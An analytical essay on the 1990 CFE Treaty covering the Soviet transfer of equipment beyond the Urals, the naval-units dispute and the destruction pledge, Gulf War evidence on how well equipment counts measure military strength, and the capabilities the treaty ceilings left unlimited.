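The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the numbers and says where the equipment went.

| Category | Moved east | To units in the east | Into storage | For replacement and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | – |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | – |
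| Artillery pieces | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 |
| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 |

A senator at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing gave a higher figure, about 75,000. He may have been counting the whole fall in Soviet ground equipment in the area since July 1988, which was 73,489 items. That fall also includes equipment the Soviet Union destroyed, exported or converted, so 57,300 is the better figure for the equipment moved.

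Some of this equipment would have left Europe without a treaty. In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 10,000 tanks and 8,500 artillery pieces from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and to disband six tank divisions. The new governments of Eastern Europe then wanted Soviet forces to leave. But according to an American intelligence paper on the website of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Soviet spokesmen at first said they would destroy all the combat equipment of those six divisions.

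Soviet officials said they moved equipment instead of destroying it because they had too little storage space west of the Urals, too few new weapons coming from the factories, and too few facilities to destroy so much in the time allowed. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990) found such explanations unconvincing. It pointed out that the Soviet Union complained about the cost of destroying tanks while building about 3,400 a year. The Senate committee took a much milder view of the transfers, but it also listed the wish to avoid destroying equipment among their causes.

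### Whether the newer equipment went east

A state that wanted to keep as much fighting power as possible would have left its best tanks in Europe, moved the next best east of the Urals and destroyed the worst. The Soviet figures do not show whether this happened, because they do not list equipment by model.

The 8,000 tanks for eastern units were meant to re-equip those units as well as fill gaps, which suggests at least some were better than the tanks already there. The stored equipment was meant to replace obsolete items as they wore out. According to the committee's report on the FAS site, the Soviet Union was also destroying older tanks and aircraft west of the Urals around the time of signature.

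This evidence is consistent with the Soviet Union keeping newer equipment and scrapping older equipment, but it does not prove that it did so. A tank could be newer than those in Siberia and still be older than most of those that stayed in Europe. Settling the question would take a breakdown by model of what the Soviet Union moved, kept in Europe and destroyed.

### Equipment still in Europe on the day of signature

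The cut-off date gave the Soviet Union a reason to report equipment as withdrawn before it had left the area. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said in October 1990 that his country would have about 76,000 items of ground equipment in the area at the end of the year. The Soviet declaration, including later corrections and the disputed naval equipment, came to about 68,000.

Some NATO officials at first suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings by as many as 40,000 weapons, according to the CBO memorandum printed after *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*. Three months later, the gap between the American estimate and the Soviet figures was less than 2,000 to 3,000. American intelligence had lost track of the equipment during the move east of the Urals, which the acting director of the CIA compared to the "Oklahoma land rush".

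Woolsey told the Senate committee that he was reasonably confident of only about 800 undeclared pieces of ground equipment. The arrival dates of about 3,000 more indicated that they were still in Europe on 19 November, but nobody could prove where they had been that day. Other observers suspected as many as 18,000. The committee concluded that nobody could ever confirm that number.

The Soviet Union had also left about 1,000 aircraft undeclared, mostly older ones standing at airfields. It added between 100 and 200 of them to its declaration and argued that the rest no longer met the treaty's definition of an aircraft.

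### The divisions declared as naval

Relabelling equipment was easier than moving it. The dispute over naval units that held up ratification began when the Soviet Union declared its holdings and assigned three divisions to its naval forces. CBO's memorandum put their equipment at about 3,500 items, and the later official figure for naval infantry and coastal defence was 3,738. The Soviet Union also left out equipment belonging to civil defence and to the Strategic Rocket Forces, its nuclear missile troops.

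| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

Article III's exceptions did not include equipment in naval units. The other signatories cared about the precedent as well as the 3,738 items, because if naval units were exempt, a state could free any division from the limits by transferring it to the navy.

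The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* on the FAS site, says it became clear that no solution would work if it required either side to give up its reading of Article III. The two sides therefore agreed on numbers. In the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow capped its naval infantry and coastal defence equipment at existing levels and promised to keep its total holdings, including this equipment, within its ceilings. To make room, it would eliminate another 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.

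These terms were more lenient than the treaty's. The Soviet Union could convert 753 of the armoured vehicles, all MT-LBs, into look-alikes, which the treaty did not count. It had to destroy or convert the other 2,985 items, but only half of them inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half of the 933 tanks was 466½. The Soviet negotiators called destroying half a tank "absurd" and agreed to 467.

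The Soviet Union could withdraw the remaining 1,492 items beyond the Urals, as long as it destroyed an equal number there. The items destroyed did not have to be the ones withdrawn, so it could send a newer tank east and cut up an old one that was already there. The other states could look for the wreckage by satellite but had no right to inspect it on the ground.

The 1,701 personnel carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces stayed outside the ceilings, under the exception for internal security forces. In return, Moscow accepted that all other land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count from then on, whichever organisation held it, unless a text specifically exempted it.

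Senators Biden, Pell and Helms had wanted to go further and ratify the treaty only on condition that Moscow accept the correct reading of Article III. Their committee thought the Soviet Union would probably have agreed under pressure. The condition would have settled the principle, but it would also have risked the treaty over a few thousand items when the Soviet general staff was already unhappy with the agreement.

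### The pledge to destroy 14,500 items

On the same day, 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union made a separate political promise to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to turn the equipment it had moved there into a strategic reserve, and not to store it in complete sets that could quickly equip a division.

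The 14,500 items in the Soviet pledge equalled about a quarter of the equipment moved east. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee describes them as part of that equipment, but under the Soviet government's text, any treaty-limited equipment beyond the Urals could count. Because the pledge also counted items regardless of quality, Moscow could meet it with the oldest tanks in Siberia and keep those it had brought from Europe.

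According to McCausland's *The CFE Treaty: A Cold War Anachronism?* (1995), Russia and Ukraine acknowledged the pledge when they and other successor states divided the Soviet allowance in May 1992. Russia missed the deadline by a wide margin. The Jamestown Foundation reported that, shortly before the deadline, a Russian general said the country lacked the money to finish and asked for three more years.

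| Category | Pledged | Destroyed shortly before the deadline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 6,000 | 1,141 | 19% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,500 | 608 | 41% |
| Artillery pieces | 7,000 | 2,709 | 39% |
| Total | 14,500 | 4,458 | 31% |

In 1996 Russia renewed the promise, with a new deadline of 2000. According to the official American history on the FAS site, Russia agreed to display tanks and armoured vehicles that had stood exposed to the weather with their hatches and engine covers open. Foreign experts could examine them before they were scrapped.

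Russia could not finish destroying the tanks by 2000 either. As a stopgap, NATO let it substitute up to 2,300 armoured combat vehicles for tanks, one for one, although it still had to destroy all 6,000 tanks eventually. Russia met the pledge more than seven years late. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia announced completion on 7 June 2003 and that the United States and its allies confirmed it.

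### How much the stored equipment mattered

Davis, the RAND analyst, called NATO's failure to prevent the transfer "the biggest single problem with the treaty". He wrote that in other times people would have considered it a monumental political blunder. NATO's policymakers had believed until late in the talks that the Soviet Union would destroy the equipment. Davis feared that a future government in Moscow could use the equipment to re-enter Eastern Europe or the Balkans, and perhaps to threaten Western Europe if NATO cut its own forces too far.

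The Heritage Foundation warned that the Soviet Union had moved most of the equipment in a matter of weeks and could bring it back as quickly if it kept the equipment in good order. The Foundation conceded that the weapons might instead rust in fields.

American officials were calmer, telling the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the stored equipment would not pose much of a threat. General Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, said the Soviet Union would need months to mobilise and train forces with it. CBO noted in its memorandum that the weapons would have to travel more than 1,500 miles to reach NATO's eastern border, and that someone would have to maintain them in a region with few Soviet units.

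These figures give Davis some support. At 300 tanks a division, as in Lussier's example, the 8,400 stored tanks could have equipped 28 divisions. The Senate committee's example of a large violation was enough equipment for 25. But a division also needs crews, officers and supplies. And if Russia took all 6,000 of the tanks it destroyed from this stock, the remaining 2,400 could have equipped only eight divisions.

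Davis also gave the best argument against his own fear. Once Soviet troops had left Eastern Europe, an army from the Russian interior would have had to cross the territory of hostile former allies, on long supply lines open to air attack. He still thought the treaty was almost entirely a gain for the West.

The Senate committee declined to blame anyone and said the only practical alternative would have been to finish the talks sooner. Another possibility was to count from an earlier date. The Heritage Foundation wanted President Bush to refuse to sign without a binding Soviet promise to destroy all equipment withdrawn since the talks opened in March 1989. Moscow might have refused, and NATO would then have risked losing the inspections and the remaining cuts.

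Russia has taken many old Soviet tanks out of storage for its war in Ukraine since 2022. The treaty's data exchanges covered only equipment in the area of application, so they cannot show how many of these tanks crossed the Urals in 1989 and 1990.

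## The 1991 Gulf War as a test of equipment counts

American and allied ground forces attacked the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait on 24 February 1991, three months after the CFE Treaty was signed. Iraq was not a party, and the fighting took place far outside the treaty's area of application. That area excluded part of south-eastern Turkey, which McCausland attributes to Turkish worries about Syria and Iraq. But Iraq's better divisions had T-72 tanks and BMP troop carriers, both of which were on the treaty's lists. They fought the American VII Corps, which had come largely from Germany with M1A1 tanks. The war therefore showed what could happen when T-72s fought M1A1s, although the treaty counted each simply as one tank.

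### Numbers and losses

In *The Victor*, a US Air Force history, Jamieson (2015) writes that a coalition of the United States and 38 other countries bombed Iraqi forces for less than a month and a half and then drove them out of Kuwait in four days. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts Coalition strength at 795,000 troops and cites estimates of Iraqi strength from 183,000 to 547,000. Biddle, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, took much of his data from the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study that the US Air Force had commissioned.

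The table sorts his figures for Iraqi ground equipment by the treaty's categories. The totals before the bombing are calculated from his figures for surviving equipment and percentage losses.

| Category | In the theatre before the bombing | Lost to air attack | Left on 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | About 3,850 | About 48% | About 2,000 |
| Other armoured vehicles | About 3,000 | About 30% | About 2,100 |
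| Artillery | – | Just under 60% | – |

Iraq began with nearly as many tanks in the theatre as the 4,080 that the Soviet successor states later allotted to Ukraine. By February, a count of aircraft would have meant little because the Coalition had defeated the Iraqi air force, and Coalition aircraft and attack helicopters flew almost unopposed.

In the ground war, Iraqi forces destroyed only 15 Coalition tanks and perhaps 25 other armoured vehicles. The US Department of Defense's *The Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) gives a wartime command estimate that Iraq lost about 3,800 tanks. That is almost all the Iraqi tanks in the table, so the estimate is probably too high. The Air Power Survey later found that the command had overcounted Iraqi armour lost to air attack by 300. VII Corps alone destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks, 1,224 troop carriers and 285 artillery pieces, and lost no more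 than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

About 240 Coalition soldiers died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle counts 148 Americans among them, while American Heritage gives 147 killed in action and 467 wounded. Israel's loss rate in its quick 1967 victory was more than ten times as high.

The best published forecast of casualties in the 1991 Gulf War was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. According to Biddle, most methods of comparing forces relied on the numbers and technical characteristics of weapons, so counting better weapons more heavily had not prevented a large error.

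Bombing alone does not explain the Coalition's low losses, because many Iraqi units still had tanks and used them. Biddle estimates that between 1,200 and 4,100 Iraqi armoured vehicles fought back. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, even 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 Coalition vehicles, four times the actual number.

The Coalition outnumbered Iraq in the theatre as a whole, but not in every battle. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size in prepared positions. Military planners normally consider such odds very poor for an attacker. The Americans destroyed the Iraqi brigade's armour in 40 minutes and lost nobody.

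### The battle of 73 Easting

The best-recorded engagement took place on 26 February near 73 Easting, a north-south map line in almost featureless desert. Three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each about the size of a reinforced company, ran into a brigade of the Tawakalna Division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. Researchers later surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed each vehicle's movements minute by minute.

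| | American force | Iraqi force |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 68 | About 100 |
| Task | Frontal attack | Defence of a 15 km front |
| Sights | Thermal, able to see through the sandstorm | Simple optics |
| Armoured vehicles lost | One to Iraqi fire, one to American fire | 113, including losses in later counterattacks |
| Casualties | One killed by Iraqi fire | About 600 |

In a heavy sandstorm, thermal sights, which detect heat, let American crews find targets more than 1,600 metres beyond the range of Iraqi optics. The M1A1's 120 mm gun fired dense depleted uranium rounds and could destroy an exposed tank with its first shot at 3,000 metres. Crews saw rounds pass through a bank of sand and the vehicle behind it, then continue into the distance.

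The leading American troop made contact at about 4 p.m. Its nine M1A1s and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. One tank made the first three kills with three shots in less than ten seconds. Across the three troops, 182 of 215 shots hit their targets, or 85 percent, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. In one sector, no one saw the Iraqis return fire for the first 18 minutes.

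The Iraqis had the advantage by item count, at about 1.5 to 1. A weighted count would have had to rate each American vehicle at about one and a half Iraqi ones just to make the two sides equal. The indices that CBO used for its scores rated the M1A1 only about a third higher than the M60A1, an American tank of the 1960s. No plausible score for the equipment alone would have predicted that the Iraqis would lose 113 vehicles and the Americans two.

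### Why Biddle thought skill decided how much the technology was worth

By 1996 two explanations of the war's outcome were common. One credited the Coalition's technology, above all its air power. The other held that the Iraqis were incompetent, outnumbered or unwilling to fight. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, describes a similar split between "technocrats" and theorists who gave most of the credit to training, skill and dedication.

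Biddle argued that neither technology nor skill could explain such low losses alone. Iraqi mistakes exposed troops to weapons that could punish those mistakes more severely than ever before, and the Americans were skilled enough to use the opportunity. He describes three kinds of mistake:

- The Republican Guard piled sand around its vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank round, and on flat desert they showed attackers where to aim from thousands of metres away. The Guard also laid almost no mines or other obstacles.
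- Iraqi units did not coordinate their weapons. They counterattacked at 73 Easting with very little artillery support and did not scout the American positions first.
- Forward observers failed to warn the main force. A one-word radio message would have been enough, and even a missed check-in could have served as an alarm.

The third mistake explains how air power could help without destroying many tanks. Because air attacks mainly targeted vehicles, Iraqi crews had learned to leave theirs and hide in shelters. When the first American rounds exploded, many thought aircraft were attacking again and stayed under cover or ran to it. By the time they tried to get back into their vehicles, the Americans had already destroyed dozens of them. With a warning, the crews could have been ready.

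Two comparisons support the argument that equipment alone did not decide the result. The US Marines fought mainly with M60A1s, which lacked thermal sights and the newer gun and armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their strength. At the Army's National Training Center in California, American units with M1A1s almost always lose mock battles to a resident force that simulates T-72s. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the Marines had the same command of the air as the Army and the resident force practises on the same ground all year.

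### The simulations

Biddle also used Janus, an Army computer simulation that represents individual weapons. He began with the historical battle, including two of the Iraqi mistakes, poor positions and the lack of warning. He then corrected mistakes, removed American technology or made the American advance less skilful, without changing the number of vehicles on either side.

| Run | Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American formation | American vehicles lost |
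|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Both | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Concentrated | 2 |
| A | Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Concentrated | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Concentrated | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | Air supremacy only | Concentrated | 39 |
| E | Both | Air supremacy only | Concentrated | 16 |
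| F | Both | Neither | Concentrated | 40 |
| G | Both | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Strung out | More than 25 |

In run A, the Iraqi tanks wait below ground level and drive up a ramp to fire only when their crews see a target. American thermal sights cannot detect the hidden tanks at long range, so the fight happens at close range. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30, while the Americans lose more than 70 percent of their vehicles.

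Correcting only one of the Iraqi mistakes makes little difference, as runs B and C show, because the other still gives the Americans a decisive opening. The value of a technology depends on which mistakes the enemy makes. Without thermal sights, the Americans lose 14 more vehicles if the Iraqis make both mistakes, but about 37 more if their only mistake is poor positions. Adding up the separate effects of sights, aircraft and skill would miss this pattern.

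Run A requires far more of the Iraqis than better-dug positions and a radio call. By default, Janus models every crew as performing to American standards, so even the base case credits the Iraqis with better gunnery than they had. The Army's own runs, which put the Iraqi hulls below ground but left the turrets exposed, gave results closer to runs B and C. The very high American losses therefore depend on an excellent Iraqi defence.

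### Objections from Press and the supporters of air power

In 1997 four analysts challenged Biddle in the journal *International Security*. One of them, Daryl Press, argued that either the Coalition's skill or its technology alone was enough to win a lopsided victory. Biddle (1997) describes Press's two main examples and responds to them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*.

As evidence about skill, Press pointed to the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled poor attacks with few losses, whereas most of the war's ground combat involved Americans attacking prepared positions. Press noted that the Marines had also counterattacked, but Biddle answered that they had struck troops on the move or gathering in unprepared areas.

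As evidence that technology mattered, Press cited Wadi al Batin, where the Iraqis fought at close range but could not penetrate the M1's armour. He concluded that even skilled defenders could not have stopped the M1. Biddle replied that at least 76 T-72s scored only four to 11 hits there but still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour. He argued that a skilled defender would have tried to get more such shots.

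Press and Biddle disagreed partly about what needed explaining. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, and he counted Israel's victory in the 1967 war as another example. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in that war. Press may be right that either advantage would have been enough to win, even if Biddle is right that such low losses required both.

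The other critics defended air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts wrote that bombing had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqi army, and objected that Biddle relied on a computer model of a single battle, 73 Easting. Thomas Keaney also called that battle unrepresentative. Biddle answered that roughly five Iraqi divisions had managed to move into VII Corps's path after the ground war began, and that other battles against this force had ended similarly. He added that the Iraqis had fought poorly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

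Mahnken and Watts proposed that the Coalition succeeded because of its better awareness of the situation and because of friction, the accidents and confusion that impede action in war. Watts later used the Gulf War in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* to argue that technology had not removed friction. Biddle also thought accurate perception was important but saw it as partly a product of skill and good equipment. The two sides were closer on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

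Published accounts give confident but conflicting verdicts on what defeated Iraq. A chapter in Lewis's *The Persian Gulf War* says air power won the war. *Jayhawk*, a history of VII Corps, says ground forces, not smart bombs, destroyed the Iraqi army. Serbia's concession after the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo strengthened the case for air power. Malkasian recalls in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that many people drew this lesson even though Kosovar troops were also fighting on the ground.

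Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, re-examined the question using evidence from the four days of ground combat. He concluded that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" and gave more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops. According to *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post that finds his evidence inconclusive, Press tested whether bombing had crippled Iraqi manoeuvre, command and communications, supplies, morale or numbers of weapons, and found that it had not. This finding is good evidence against the claim that bombing had already beaten the Iraqi army, but weaker evidence against Biddle's account, in which a willing, well-supplied crew could still be in a shelter when it was needed in its tank.

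The evidence favours a combination of skill and technology, but the Battle of 73 Easting alone does not show how much each contributed across the war. The Strategy Bridge warns that each battle in the campaign was different. Both main accounts of the ground war still treat training as important, and no CFE ceiling covered it.

### What people said about the treaty at the time

RAND analyst Davis wrote to the Senate eight months after the war. He cited Iraq only as evidence that air attacks could devastate a Russian army marching west, and he did not conclude that equal ceilings had failed.

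In his pre-war paper warning against reliance on parity, he also distinguished nominal equality from equality in the forces each side could bring to central Europe as a war there continued. He considered much deeper cuts, to perhaps 6,600 to 8,100 NATO tanks, and concluded that at such low levels the outcome would depend more on competence in manoeuvre and command. If so, lower ceilings would make the remaining equipment a poorer guide to strength.

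In its November 1991 report, nine months after the war, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee still described the military balance largely by numbers. It stressed that the treaty would keep Soviet forces well below NATO's combined total and prevent either alliance from launching a large offensive at short notice. Because the ceilings now favoured the West in quantity as well as quality, American senators had little reason to worry that equal numbers might hide an American advantage.

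Soviet officers had more reason to worry, but the evidence for what they thought is indirect. *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (2020), a reposted essay from the 1990s, says that the Russian military read the outcome "sadly" and that Russians had been writing of a "military-technical revolution" for more than a decade, so the war would have confirmed an existing fear. This is a Western account of Russian opinion about the war, not the treaty. It makes it plausible, but does not establish, that officers in Moscow thought numerical parity had lost some of its value.

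McCausland worked on the CFE negotiations for the US Army and then commanded an artillery battalion in VII Corps during the war. Writing four years later, he called the weapons in such talks complex components of a country's military capability, but he thought the treaty produced balanced forces and served American interests. He also valued its inspections and information exchanges, which would be useful regardless of how well the counts measured fighting power.

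### What the war implies for a weighted count

The simulations show a weakness of the item count. Between the base case and run F, the number of American tanks stays the same, but losses rise from two vehicles to 40 because the Americans no longer have thermal sights or air supremacy. A weighted count could at least include the sights in its scores. The treaty also left out reconnaissance and guided munitions, which contributed to the Coalition's advantage.

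A weighted count would fail in a different comparison, between the base case and run A. Each side has the same equipment in both, so any score based on equipment would be identical. Yet the Americans destroy about 43 vehicles for each one they lose in the base case and only about 0.6 in run A. No score for the M1A1 can fit both results, because the difference comes from how the Iraqis fight.

In his reply to Press, Biddle suspected that the Coalition's losses would have been much the same if the Iraqis had used American equipment as badly as they used their own. If so, replacing every T-72 with an M1A1 would have raised Iraq's weighted count considerably but added little to its ability to defend itself. A weighted count would mislead in the same way if Press is right that superior skill could have been enough without better weapons. Good scores for equipment would have solved the problem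 only if technology explained nearly everything.

Equal numbers could still have been meaningful in Europe. Biddle thought that new weapons widened the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but made much less difference when both sides were equally skilled. In run A, where both sides perform to roughly American standards, the attackers have better technology but still lose more vehicles than the defenders. By this reasoning, an item count is a fairer measure between armies of similar competence than the Gulf War suggests.

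It is uncertain whether the Soviet army's skill was close enough to NATO's. Biddle judged that an offensive using Soviet-style tactics, even in more varied terrain than a desert, would need very skilled handling to avoid exposing itself to a capable defender with advanced weapons. That would have helped NATO in the war the treaty's negotiators most feared, but Biddle was assessing tactics, not measuring the skill of Soviet crews.

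The negotiators could hardly have added skill to either kind of count. Biddle complained in 1996 that nobody had studied the skills of national armies systematically, although analysts had spent more than 30 years improving their measurements of weapons. An inspector could check the calibre of a parked tank's gun, but not whether the crew would dig the tank in properly or respond to a warning in time. Biddle also warned the United States against cutting training to pay for new weapons. Under a weighted limit, a state that did so could use up more of its allowance while its army grew weaker.

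## Military capabilities the ceilings left out

Besides skill, which nobody could have counted, the CFE Treaty put no ceiling on satellites, guided bombs, air-defence missiles, transport aircraft or warships. These are force multipliers, meaning that they can make counted weapons such as tanks and fighters more effective in battle without adding to the count.

Suppose a state holds n fighters, each worth w on its own, and that tanker aircraft, radar aircraft and guided bombs together raise the value of each fighter by a fraction m. Its air force is then worth:

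Value = n × w × (1 + m)

An item count records only the number of fighters, and a weighted count multiplies that number by the worth of each fighter. If 100 fighters are worth 1 each and air refuelling lets them do a quarter more work, they are worth 125 but still count as 100 by either measure. Enemy air defences can reduce the fighters' worth below their weighted count.

A state at its ceiling can therefore still grow stronger by raising m. *Asymmetrical Arms Control*, Torben Schütz's 2019 paper for the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), argues that the ceilings encouraged this by giving states a reason to improve the weapons they were allowed and to invest in kinds the treaty did not count.

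### What the treaty did not limit

The negotiators argued at length over which weapons make an offensive possible. They settled on five categories that an attacker has to use together, according to *A Framework for Arms Control* (2021) by Richter, a retired German colonel who later represented Germany in talks on the treaty. The parties also limited one kind of supporting equipment, armoured bridge-laying vehicles, because Europe's rivers slow an attack. Germany wanted limits on troops too, since the treaty on its unification had capped its own, but the parties put the troop limits in a separate agreement that was not legally binding.

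The table lists the main omissions. Some of the reasons are inferences from the definitions or from later disputes.

| Capability | Effect on counted weapons | Likely reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and command systems | Show crews where the enemy is | Hard to define and inspect; leading states wanted to keep their advantage |
| Guided munitions | Let one aircraft or gun do the work of several | Small and hard to tell from unguided ones |
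| Air defence | Protects tanks and makes enemy aircraft less useful | Governments saw it as defensive |
| Transport and tanker aircraft | Bring in forces from outside the area; extend the range of fighters | They carry no weapons |
| Naval forces | Add aircraft and firepower from the sea | The United States wanted them left out |
| Sea-launched missiles | Hit targets that would otherwise need combat aircraft | They belong to naval forces |
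| Armed drones | Do some of the work of artillery and aircraft | Armies had hardly any in 1990 |

Guided munitions are the clearest example of a capability that would have been hard to limit in practice. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Russian Efforts to Acquire Precision Conventional Strike and Defense Capability* points out that they are small and often the same size as unguided weapons. To tell them apart, an inspector would have had to open them up, which their owner would have been very unlikely to allow.

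Richter (2016), in *Reviving Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, gives four reasons why limits on satellites, sensors and software would be unrealistic. National defence depends on these systems, and the leading industrial states will not give up their technological lead. The parties could hardly agree on a definition of the relevant software or verify a limit on it. Attempting such limits could also disrupt global negotiations on nuclear weapons and space.

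Refusal to include a capability mattered most for naval forces. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, one American argument for exempting them was their mobility. Yet the treaty counted aircraft, which can leave a treaty area before an inspection and return afterwards even faster than ships can. The exemption also suited the United States, which had the strongest navy and needed the sea to reinforce Europe. As a result, a bomber at an airfield in the area counted as one combat aircraft, while a cruise missile on a ship offshore did not count even if it could destroy the same target.

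The treaty's definition of combat aircraft excluded transport aircraft, tanker aircraft and radar aircraft built on airliners. The treaty also left out air defence. This made sense for a treaty against surprise attack, since missiles that can only shoot down aircraft cannot seize territory, though they can protect an army that is seizing it.

### Early proposals to limit quality

Soon after the treaty was signed, some analysts wanted to add limits on weapon quality. Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, pointed out that states could replace old weapons one for one with much better ones.

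Krause cited SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a warning. The agreement limited the number of nuclear missile launchers, but both countries kept improving accuracy and fitting several warheads to each missile. Americans came to fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles, even though the number of launchers remained limited.

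He proposed four kinds of measure, starting with the easiest to accept:

- States would tell one another how many weapons they were producing and which models they planned to replace.
- They would ban or limit the deployment of particular new weapons, or of new guns, missiles and armour for existing ones.
- They would limit how many weapons of a given type they produced each year.
- They would restrict tests of new weapons, without trying to control basic research.

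These measures would have worked at different points in a weapon's life. A limit on production, for example, would have slowed modernisation without requiring anyone to rate the quality of individual tanks. A limit on tests could have stopped a weapon before any state had so many that it would resist giving them up.

Krause wanted to restrict only those improvements that might make a first strike attractive or provoke neighbours into buying similar weapons. His candidates included stealth aircraft, "smart" missiles, mobile air defences and defences against short-range ballistic missiles. Whether a weapon was destabilising would depend on how other states saw it and on military doctrine, so the parties would have to negotiate each case. They might, for instance, encourage better anti-tank weapons while slowing the improvement of tanks.

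His own account shows why governments were unlikely to agree. He called the difficulty of verifying most limits on modernisation "extreme", especially when an owner refitted an existing vehicle or aircraft. The United States also wanted to keep its technological lead for wars outside Europe, and the Gulf War had just strengthened that wish. Even the mildest measure, monitoring arms factories in the treaty area, had met resistance during the CFE talks. The United States proposed it but dropped the idea when its own allies objected.

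Even without a treaty, cost slowed modernisation somewhat. Krause reports that an M-1 tank cost three times as much as an M-60 after adjusting for inflation, and that the real cost of new weapons had been rising by about 5 percent a year. A state with a flat budget therefore could not replace every old tank with a new one. But it could spend money on equipment the treaty did not count that made its remaining tanks more useful.

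### What the 1999 adaptation changed

The adapted treaty of 1999 kept the same five categories. The consolidated text, published in the Dutch official treaty series as *Verdrag inzake Conventionele Strijdkrachten in Europa* (Tractatenblad, 2001), keeps the 1990 definition of a tank, still covers only land territory, and explicitly excludes unarmed transport helicopters from its definition of combat helicopters.

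The changes concerned who could hold equipment and where. A national ceiling limited how much equipment each state could own across the whole treaty area, while a territorial ceiling limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, whoever owned them. According to Richter, most states could temporarily exceed their territorial ceilings by 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles and 420 artillery pieces for exercises or in a crisis. In the flank states, the tank allowance was only 153, roughly enough for a reinforced brigade.

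These territorial ceilings would have limited one effect of better transport, because any tanks NATO flew or shipped into Poland would have counted against Poland's ceiling as soon as they arrived. But the aircraft and ships that carried them would still not have counted, and neither would missiles that could strike from elsewhere.

The adaptation also weakened an assumption behind the original item count. Richter reports that the parties had expected the better equipment of some allies to offset the poorer equipment of others in the same alliance. This was plausible when the ceilings applied to two large groups, each with both old and new weapons, but much less so under national ceilings, because a state with old tanks could not rely on a neighbour's new ones.

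### What Russia and NATO complained about

In the years that followed, each side worried most about weapons the ceilings did not cover. Richter lists Russian complaints about NATO's air transport, rapid-reaction forces and long-range missiles. American Tomahawk missiles on ships in the Baltic or the Black Sea could reach targets deep inside Russia, including Moscow.

NATO had similar complaints about Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. The S-400 air-defence system can hit aircraft up to 400 km away, and the Iskander can hit ground targets about 500 km away. Together with anti-ship missiles, these weapons could delay reinforcements to the Baltic states. Tanks in Germany would then be less useful for defending Estonia, although their number would not have changed.

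The Heinrich Böll Foundation warned that the Western lead would not last. It estimated that Russia had narrowed the gap in cruise missiles and guided bombs from 10 to 20 years in the 1990s to perhaps five to seven. It also noted that the American Senate had ruled out further limits on conventional strike weapons and missile defence when it approved a nuclear treaty with Russia. This protected the American advantage but left rivals free to acquire the same capabilities.

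Both sides' complaints show that by then a comparison of tanks and aircraft covered only part of what governments feared. They do not prove that either side was planning an attack. Richter finds Russian fears of a NATO invasion from the Baltic states unconvincing, and he thinks an attack on NATO would make little strategic sense for Russia.

### Limits on movement and a test of sufficiency

Richter proposes a regional agreement for the Baltic that would treat old and new weapons differently. States would limit the heavy forces permanently stationed near the border, the equipment stored there and the size of exercises. They would also restrict or freeze the number of long-range missiles in the region. States with such missiles elsewhere would have to notify the others before moving them within striking distance, and inspectors could visit them in port. States would also exchange information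 on their air transport.

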